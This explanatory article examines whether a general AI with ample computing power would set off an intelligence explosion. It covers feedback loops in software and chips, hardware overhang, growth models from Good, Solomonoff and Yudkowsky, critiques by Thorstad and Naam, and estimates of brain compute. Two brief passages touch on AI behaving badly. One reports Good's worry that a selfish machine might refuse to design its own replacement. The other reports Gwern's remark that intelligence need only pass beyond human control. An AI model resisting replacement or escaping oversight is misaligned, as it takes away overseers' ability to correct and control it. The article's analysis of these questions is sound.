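# Intelligence explosion and computing power: would one general AI on enough hardware set off rapid gains in chips and in AI design?

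## What the claim says and what it depends on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round of improvement comes faster than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. Later writers tied it to Moore's law, the long trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. This led to the more specific claim that a general AI with enough computing power will improve its own software, design better chips and help to build more of them, at a pace human engineers cannot match.

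Some people who build AI now think this could happen soon. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that preliminary evidence suggests it could, and its 22 authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Many other researchers reject the idea altogether, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as still divided over whether such a loop is possible.

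Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about the full range of human intellectual work, including research on AI and on chips. It is less clear how to tell when one has arrived. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes a common feeling that AGI would need roughly human performance on most of the abilities that tests measure. The AI researcher François Chollet instead thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. By that standard, a system could pass every test and still fall short if it needed a huge amount of data to learn each new skill.

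Compute is computing power used for AI. Engineers measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute produces a model, experiment compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models. The three uses largely compete for the same chips, so running AI researchers leaves fewer chips for testing ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest.

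Takeoff, finally, is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. People usually argue about its speed.

### The chain of premises

Written out, the claim has four steps:

1. An AGI can do the research that improves AI, because that research is intellectual work.
2. Computing power turns one AGI into a workforce. With enough chips it can run in many copies, or faster than a person thinks, or both.
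3. This workforce can improve the things that limit it: its software, the quality of its chips and the number of its chips.
4. Each improvement makes the workforce larger, faster or more able, so the next improvement arrives sooner.

An AGI can do AI research by definition, so the uncertainty is whether anyone will build a system that meets the definition. Some tasks, such as choosing which problem is worth a year's work, might still need a person. However, the feedback loop in software doesn't require an AGI. A system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start it, and Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

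Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from OpenAI's inference compute, which they think is enough to generate roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which can stand for a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about twenty million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that frontier companies employ. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of two million to 200 million.

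The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models do. If it cost a hundred times more, the central figure would drop to 200,000 researchers, which is still a lot. A more serious problem is that a headcount may not measure anything useful. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard economic model of research assumes enough weak researchers can substitute for any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right. Twenty million copies may be worth much less than the headcount suggests if the system is a middling researcher, or more if it is a brilliant one.

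The definition of AGI provides no support for the last two steps. A workforce of any size can run short of data or of chips for experiments, run out of easy discoveries, or have to wait for a training run to finish.

### Three loops

Some limits on an AI system are quicker to change than others, so it helps to treat each as a separate feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, divides them this way.

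In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods of AI using existing chips. Suppose an AI system finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. Its developer can use the freed compute to train a better model or run more copies, and these can look for further savings. The main delay is training a new model, which currently takes around three months. Some improvements to finished models take much less time.

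In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI. Forethought envisions AI automating all the cognitive research work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. The number of factories stays the same, but each one makes better chips. This loop has a delay of many months, because manufacturers have to fit new technology into their factories and then print a stock of chips.

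In the chip-production loop, AI helps to build more chips, factories and power supply, which are then used to run more AI. New factories take years to build. The loop also needs physical work from robots or construction crews, whereas AGI is defined only by its ability to do intellectual work. Of the three loops, this one depends least on new ideas, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many things while raw materials last. Forethought rates it the most likely of the three to accelerate eventually.

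A weaker form of the chip-production loop doesn't require robots: a company earns more money from better AI and spends it on chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening within individual AI companies.

### Compute as trigger and as brake

AI runs on chips. Both sides start from this fact, and they draw opposite predictions from it.

One prediction is that cheap, plentiful chips set off the loop. If the first AGI arrives when the world has far more computing power than one copy needs, its developer can run a vast number of copies at once, or fewer copies very fast. This surplus is called hardware overhang. The cheaper chips are when somebody solves the software problem, the bigger the overhang and the more abrupt the takeoff.

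The other prediction is that scarce chips slow the loop down. AI researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by trying it, and trying it takes compute. A company with 2,000 researchers and 200,000 chips for experiments has 100 chips per researcher. If it added twenty million AI researchers, each would have about a hundredth of a chip. They could think much harder about which experiment to run, which would surely help, but past some point they would be waiting for chips. The result would be a compute-limited takeoff, whose speed depends on how fast computing power grows, however able the researchers are.

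These predictions are more compatible than they seem, because the overhang argument concerns inference compute when AGI arrives, while the scarcity argument concerns experiment compute in the months and years afterwards. A person could accept both and expect a sudden start followed by slow progress. Believers and sceptics mainly disagree about how far clever thinking and small experiments can replace large experiments.

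Chan and colleagues narrow this to a question that could in principle be answered, which is whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data available imply that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not change this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor, so a fixed stock of chips supports no more experiments of the required relative size than before. If small experiments predict large-scale results well enough, computing power limits progress much less. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and more research might improve the method.

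The kind of compute an argument concerns therefore matters. Tadepalli models a software-driven explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but the model includes only inference compute, and Tadepalli states that it does not cover shortages of compute for training or experiments. A favourable result from such a model therefore does not weaken the scarcity argument.

### Jump, faster growth, rising growth

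"AI will speed up AI research" can describe at least three different futures. Take some measure of AI progress that doubles once a year without AI's help, and use invented numbers. In a one-time jump, AI assistance brings an extra eightfold gain during the first year and growth then returns to its old pace. In steady growth at a faster rate, the measure doubles every six months and goes on doing so. In growth whose rate keeps rising, the first doubling takes a full year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Counting only completed doublings, progress relative to the start looks like this:

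| Time elapsed | No AI help | One-time jump | Steady, faster growth | Rising growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 years | 8 | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 years | 16 | 128 | 256 | 128 |
| 4½ years | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |

Only the last column is an intelligence explosion, and for two years nobody could tell it from no help at all. The jump looks the most dramatic and then peters out. (Followed to the letter, the rising column reaches infinity at five years. Hardly anyone expects a real process to do that, and some limit would break the pattern first.)

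Short-lived jumps in progress are easy to produce. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If these programs already reach 50% of the possible efficiency, an AI system can at most double it, however capable the system is. AI might make many such improvements within a few months, and to outsiders the burst of progress would look like takeoff.

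Ord observes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year and bring many of the dangers people fear from an intelligence explosion.

These futures are easy to confuse because sources define "intelligence explosion" differently, and people who agree on what happens can still disagree on whether it counts as one. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a growth rate that rises without any increase in outside inputs such as human staff or chips. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* describes each round as faster than the last and calls the result "exponential growth",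 but exponential growth has a constant growth rate and belongs in the middle of the table.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, and Ord points out that the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. No scale for general intelligence is more natural than the others.

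### Why automation does not imply acceleration

The ability of a machine to design better machines does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow. Even if machines did all the research, progress might not accelerate, because the research could yield less over time.

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and their software has just doubled in efficiency, so the same chips now run twice as many of them. Suppose also, generously, that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If the next doubling takes three times as much research as the last one, the larger workforce needs one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. If it takes only one and a half times as much research, they finish in three-quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. If it takes exactly twice as much, the pace stays the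 same. Whether the workforce grows faster than discoveries get harder depends on what economists call the returns to research (r), the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the research effort put into it. In this simple setting, progress accelerates only if r is above one.

Full automation would probably still bring a large initial speed-up, because millions of AI researchers would replace a few thousand human ones. Forethought distinguishes this speed-up from later progress, which may slow again if the feedback loop is too weak. A company could therefore have AI do all its research, several times faster than before, without having reached an intelligence explosion.

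Acceleration also doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough while AI labour gets cheaper fast enough. People might also keep doing research that AI could do. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" when AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost, and note that regulation or slow adoption could keep humans in their jobs well past that point.

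Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and each has gaps that another might help fill. Extrapolated hardware trends suggest how much compute would be available to an AGI, but not what it could do with it. Historical analogies come from feedback loops that always included people. Growth models can show what follows from an assumption, but Ord proves that measurements over a limited interval can't confirm an explosion or rule one out without strong assumptions about the form of the equations. The data used in these models come mostly from statistics on past research, gathered while compute was growing rapidly, and Chan and colleagues warn that gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. Experiments can separate the effects of software and compute, but so far only at scales well below the frontier. Engineering and industrial data describe chips and factories that humans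 still largely design and build. Observations inside AI companies are the most direct evidence about the feedback loop, but the companies supply most of them. METR (2026), an evaluation nonprofit, reviewed a survey of model use in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged it little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions among other faults. Forecasters draw on all of these sources and have to guess where the evidence is missing.

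## The original argument from Moore's law

Good (1965) made the first version of the argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, without relying on trends in chips. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those would design even better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

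In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how that machine might come about. He thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. Its builders could educate it, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a cheaper and larger machine. Good worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

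Each machine could design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1 on some scale, and its successors reach 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 2. Good's premises allow this sequence, and they don't specify how long each design takes. An explosion depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how soon it arrives. Moore's law seemed to offer a way to estimate both.

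### Researchers that get cheaper

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, assumed that the cost of computing power halves every four years because computer scientists keep finding improvements. Once a machine can do a computer scientist's work, people can buy more computer scientists. Training the first machine is expensive, but copying its memory into a second one costs very little. When there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, twice as many researchers are at work, and the halving time drops from four years to two.

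Let *c* be the size of the whole research community, people and machines together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the amount spent on machines each year, in units where *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the human community in one year at starting prices. Solomonoff's two assumptions are then:

d*c*/d*t* = *R x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*

In the first equation, the community grows each year by whatever that year's money buys. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. When *c* is fixed at 1, computing power per dollar must double every four years, so *A* = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

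Rewriting the second equation as d*x*/d*t* = *A c x* and dividing it by the first gives d*x*/d*c* = *A c*/*R*. Integrating from the starting point gives *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/(2*R*), and putting this back into the first equation leaves a single equation for the community:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2

When *c* is large, the *c*<sup>2</sup> term is much larger than the others. A community twice the size grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that the community would reach infinite size after 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

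Most of the growth comes at the end. With *R* = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, about six weeks before the equation breaks down.

To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth would cost 100 billion dollars. If that price halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to *R* = 0.1 and puts the infinity around 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

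He also acknowledged the argument's weakest assumption, that radically new technologies would keep arriving. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because they had done so in the past, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For the ones nobody had yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

### Researchers that get faster

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. In *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This is an early form of the hardware overhang argument. He considered superhuman intelligence, rather than fast hardware, the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would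 only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, based his argument on fast hardware. His 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, as quoted in Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), opens by asking what happens to the two-year doubling of computing speed when computer-based AIs do the research. In November of that year, he answered in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, that computing power would go to infinity four years after the AIs doing the research reached human equivalence.

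The arithmetic is simple. Doubling the speed of chips takes two years of researchers' thinking. AI researchers at the human level need two calendar years for the first doubling. They then move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so the next two years of thinking take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

In Good's argument the machines get cleverer, while in Yudkowsky's they only get faster. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called these an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion, and either could in principle happen without the other. The economist Robin Hanson had already replied on the mailing list that computer power does not equal smartness (Hanson 1996). Someone defending the series answered in the same thread that it doesn't have to, because greater speed is enough if the machines start at the human level.

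The defender has a point, because a researcher of ordinary ability running a thousand times faster than a person would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks. But a speed explosion can't supply an idea that no human could have had in any amount of time, or shorten an experiment that takes a month. Progress also hasn't always depended on faster thinking. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Hanson's collection from an online discussion of Vinge's essay, one participant observed that progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed.

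Yudkowsky soon backed away from the series. In a September 1998 message, he called it an illustration of positive feedback and not a technical argument. He now thought the scenario implausible, since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He still called it a "pessimistic projection", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence. His later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on reinvested thinking as an open problem, whereas Good had written that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

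### When each doubling costs more

Hanson made a better objection than the one about smartness in the message that Yudkowsky was answering in 1996. He wrote that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. But Moore's law depends on research, which can also get harder.

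Suppose each doubling of speed takes *k* times as much research as the one before, while the researchers work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling. Then each doubling takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the total time for all the doublings is 2 + 2(*k*/2) + 2(*k*/2)<sup>2</sup> + …, which adds up to 4/(2 − *k*) years if *k* is below 2. If *k* is 2 or more, the terms never shrink and the sum has no finite value.

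| Calendar time | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second doubling | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 13.5 months | 2 years |
| Fourth doubling | 3 months | 10 months | 2 years |
| First ten doublings together | just under 4 years | 7.5 years | 20 years |
| All doublings | 4 years | 8 years | no finite end |

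Yudkowsky's series is the column for *k* = 1. At *k* = 2 the AI researchers keep Moore's law going at its old pace and achieve nothing more, despite becoming a thousand times faster. Above 2 they fall behind it. (In terms of the returns to research, *k* below 2 is the same condition as *r* above one.)

Being below the threshold may make little difference in practice. With *k* = 1.9, the formula reaches infinity after 40 years, but the first three doublings take 2, 1.9 and 1.8 years, which is too gradual to call an explosion. With *k* = 1.99, reaching infinity takes 400 years.

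Solomonoff's equations have the same threshold, although his researchers become more numerous through purchases and don't get faster. Discoveries get harder if we divide the right-hand side of his second equation by *x*<sup>β</sup>, so that each doubling of *x* takes *k* = 2<sup>β</sup> times as much research as the last. By the same steps as before, d*c*/d*t* is then proportional, for large *c*, to *c* raised to the power 2/(1 + β). The community reaches infinite size in finite time only if that power is above 1, which requires β below 1 and therefore *k* below 2. If *k* is exactly 2, the community grows exponentially. His original equations have β = 0, so they too assume that the thousandth discovery is no harder than the first.

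The series also treats thinking as the only input to chip research. Research needs test wafers, measuring equipment and money too, and these don't increase a thousandfold when an AI thinks a thousand times faster. Another assumption is that factories can immediately turn a finished design into chips for the researchers to run on. Suppose the first two-year doubling consists of 18 months of research, which speeds up, and six months of factory work, which doesn't. With *k* = 1, the next doublings take 15 months and then 10.5 months, and later ones approach six months. Computing power ends up growing at four times its old pace, but the growth rate stops rising, so computing power never reaches infinity.

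Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted even the two-year doubling he started from. Leitl (1996) wrote to the same list that chips were already in "the saturation zone", with memory bandwidth hardly rising and the limits of lithography (printing circuits with light) ahead. This was premature for transistor counts, which rose on the best circuits from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That is about 25 doublings in 50 years, though human engineers needed a rapidly growing research effort to sustain them.

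### Whether the growth would last

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks believers in the singularity hypothesis have never justified their growth assumptions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that a long period of accelerating growth will then leave them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim implausible at the outset, so he thinks it needs unusually strong evidence.

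Rapid growth often stops, so past growth alone does not show that it will continue. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which world population, growing hyperbolically, would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad then gives reasons to expect AI progress to slow in the same way. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that this difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so an AI researcher would face it too. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

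That last step leaves out the supply of researchers, which also compounds. One of Thorstad's own examples is chip research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while Moore's law continued. Spread over about 21 two-year doublings, that decline gives a *k* of roughly 1.14. With that *k*, the series still ends, but after 4.7 years instead of four. Ideas surely do get harder to find, but that doesn't by itself refute the argument. The estimate applies to AI researchers only if the old trend holds and research effort is the input that matters, and Thorstad has reasons to doubt both.

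His point about bottlenecks is a stronger objection. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and energy, and he finds it implausible that all of these would become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The factory example shows that this objection holds even if *k* is low. However, such a bottleneck limits the speed of progress without stopping it.

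Thorstad notes that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing more of them together produces more heat than engineers can easily remove, and that a new factory costs billions. These are good reasons to expect any explosion in chips to end, but they don't show how far it would get first, or whether the software loop would reach its own limits as soon.

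Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, today's computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972, and Thorstad asks what notion of intelligence could make that true. The question is fair, but the gains in chess and Go look linear partly because the rating scale is logarithmic. Also, none of the five tasks measures how fast a system makes further AI progress, which is the performance that matters for the loop.

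Thorstad is most convincing against Chalmers, who argued for sustained growth by proposing that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing important, though the difference in intelligence between them was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and can't support a claim about a long run of improvements. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many people more intelligent than Turing would have been far worse at designing one.

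This shows that an explosion would not "unquestionably" follow. It doesn't show that one is unlikely, unless one shares Thorstad's view of how implausible the claim was to begin with. Part of that implausibility comes from the amount of growth he is arguing against, which continues until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. Most of his objections would not apply to a loop that accelerated for a few years and then flattened out.

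### Whether better minds are harder to design

The writer Ramez Naam argued more specifically in 2014 that designing minds may get harder faster than the minds improve. He compared it with computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the computation for a system twice as large. If designing intelligence works the same way, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, which is too little to sustain an intelligence explosion.

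The 70% figure assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI with twice the team's design ability can handle twice the difficulty, which multiplies the intelligence it can build by √2, and √2 is about 70% of the AI's own level of 2. But this calculation starts from the team's own intelligence of 1, when it should start from 2, the intelligence of the mind the team has already built. The AI should therefore be able to build a mind of √2 times 2, or 2.83, which is more than its own level. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who quotes Naam at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, makes the simpler objection that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort.

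Naam is more careful in his follow-up post. He defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and includes a chart by one of his readers, in which a mind of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, successive machines have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4 but never passing it. Nearly every non-linear difficulty in the chart leads to a similar ceiling. The chart thus models the gap in Good's argument, which is that each machine can be better than the last without an explosion.

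The ceiling exists only if every generation gets the same fixed amount of computation and starts from scratch. Gwern objects to the fixed resources because an AI that needs more computation for its next improvement can get more. Letting each machine build on its predecessors' work also removes the ceiling, even without new hardware. With quadratic difficulty, each doubling of intelligence then takes four times as much research as the last, but the minds doing it are twice as able, so it takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take four, eight and sixteen. Intelligence rises by the same amount every year without limit, which is the *k* = 4 case and nowhere near an explosion.

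So Naam is right about what would follow from quadratic difficulty, apart from the ceiling, but he lacks evidence that AI research is quadratically difficult. Gwern shows that the analogy with hard computational problems is weak. Theorems about such problems typically concern exact answers in the worst case, and practical work rarely requires an exact answer or a guarantee for the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet programmers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Similarly, AI researchers only need to find a better training method, not the best one.

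Gwern also rejects escape velocity as the test. Good's and Vinge's arguments require only that intelligence pass beyond human control, not that it grow without limit. Diminishing returns can still leave a decisive advantage. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but humans dominate the planet. Gwern calculates that a 2016 chess program rated 3358 would score about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882, and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

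This is a good answer to anyone who thinks complexity theory makes powerful AI impossible or unimportant. It is a much weaker defence of the doubling series, because a machine can be far more capable than any person and still take longer to make each improvement than the one before. Gwern proposes offsetting diminishing returns with more computing power, but the machine can do that only as fast as it can get chips.

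## How much hardware would be waiting for the first AGI

An AGI that needs more chips to keep improving may have to wait for someone to make them, unless plenty of spare chips exist when it first runs. Whether they do depends on how much computing power one AGI needs and on what delayed its development. Long before anyone knew how to build an AGI, people tried to estimate the computing power it would need from how much computation a human brain does.

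### Computers as powerful as a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known version of the hardware argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He claimed that AI improves about as fast as the computers available to its researchers. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once a computer as powerful as a brain cost about $1,000, which he expected to happen in the 2020s.

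Moravec blamed AI's poor record on a lack of hardware. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but shrinking budgets kept the typical AI program at about a million instructions per second, which he considered barely enough to match an insect. From 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and they began to read text and recognise speech.

He based his estimate for the brain on the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

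Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of the brain, doubted this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate by a factor of ten to a hundred, though Sandberg mistakenly wrote that it made Moravec's figure too small. He also tried counting the signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10<sup>16</sup>, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, since evolution can produce one large neuron or two small ones with the same resources.

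In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom based his estimate of the brain's computing power on synapses, the connections between neurons. He multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. He treated this as roughly the most computing power needed to match a brain, and Moravec's figure as the least.

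The most thorough attempt is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which draws on conversations with more than 30 experts and compares several methods:

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Edge and motion detection in the retina, multiplied by brain volume | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Bostrom | 100 signals a second at every synapse, 5 bits each | 10<sup>17</sup> |
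| Carlsmith, brain mechanisms | 0.1 to 1 signal a second at every synapse, 1 to 100 FLOP each | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | Image-recognition networks, multiplied up to the whole brain | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Carlsmith, retina | Neural networks that predict the retina's output, multiplied up | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Carlsmith, energy | The most ordinary FLOP that physics allows on the brain's 20 watts | about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

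Carlsmith thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and he sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. He has the least trust in estimates based on the retina. The retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting, but the networks that imitate it may use far more computation than those functions require.

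These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough for an AGI. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing one. The count gives a number that is enough, but a better design might need fewer. The uncertainty greatly affects the size of an AI workforce. A computer that performs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second could run a million AGIs at Carlsmith's favoured figure but only one at his upper extreme.

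### Whether software follows hardware

Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 a $10,000 graphics processor could perform about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. The largest supercomputer had passed that mark by 2005, when Bostrom added a postscript saying that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. So brain-scale hardware, at least by the lowest of the main estimates, existed for many years without an AGI to run on it.

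This is some evidence against the second half of the argument, but it is weaker than it looks. A supercomputer used to simulate nuclear weapons doesn't help AI research, and Bostrom had warned that AI researchers might wait another decade for machines of that size. The true requirement could also be much higher than 10<sup>14</sup>.

In a 1998 peer commentary, Robin Hanson challenged the idea that faster hardware sets the pace of AI progress. He asked why, if it did, we shouldn't fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with a supercomputer each have enough computing power by year 14. But Moravec thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in that time, which implies that computing power is only one of the inputs.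 Hanson pointed out that without a limit on how fast a larger staff can work, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap, then hire millions of people.

Some researchers thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, believed only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec had also been too optimistic. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he estimated that computers were a million times too weak and thought engineers could close the gap in ten years.

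### Why a late AGI might take off faster

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked what each side of this disagreement should expect after the first AGI arrives. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their argument:

1. More computing power makes an AGI more effective, because it can run faster, in more copies or as a bigger version.
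2. If hardware is the last obstacle, someone builds the first AGI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. The project has little computing power left for copies, so the workforce grows only as fast as hardware does.
3. If software is the last obstacle, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, an ordinary budget pays for many copies at once, and takeoff can be abrupt.
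4. Someone who thinks the software is easy should therefore expect an early AGI and a gradual takeoff. Someone who thinks it is hard should expect a late AGI and an abrupt one.

Suppose a computer that can run one AGI costs a billion dollars today and its price halves every two years. A billion dollars would then buy enough hardware for one AGI if the software were ready today, but for about a thousand if the software took another twenty years. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, made the same point about how fast an AI could run.

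Sandberg leaned towards thinking that software was the obstacle. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so that 10,000 people working for one year couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten. According to Moravec's history, AI programs ran on very little of the new hardware until 1990, which could instead explain part of the lag.

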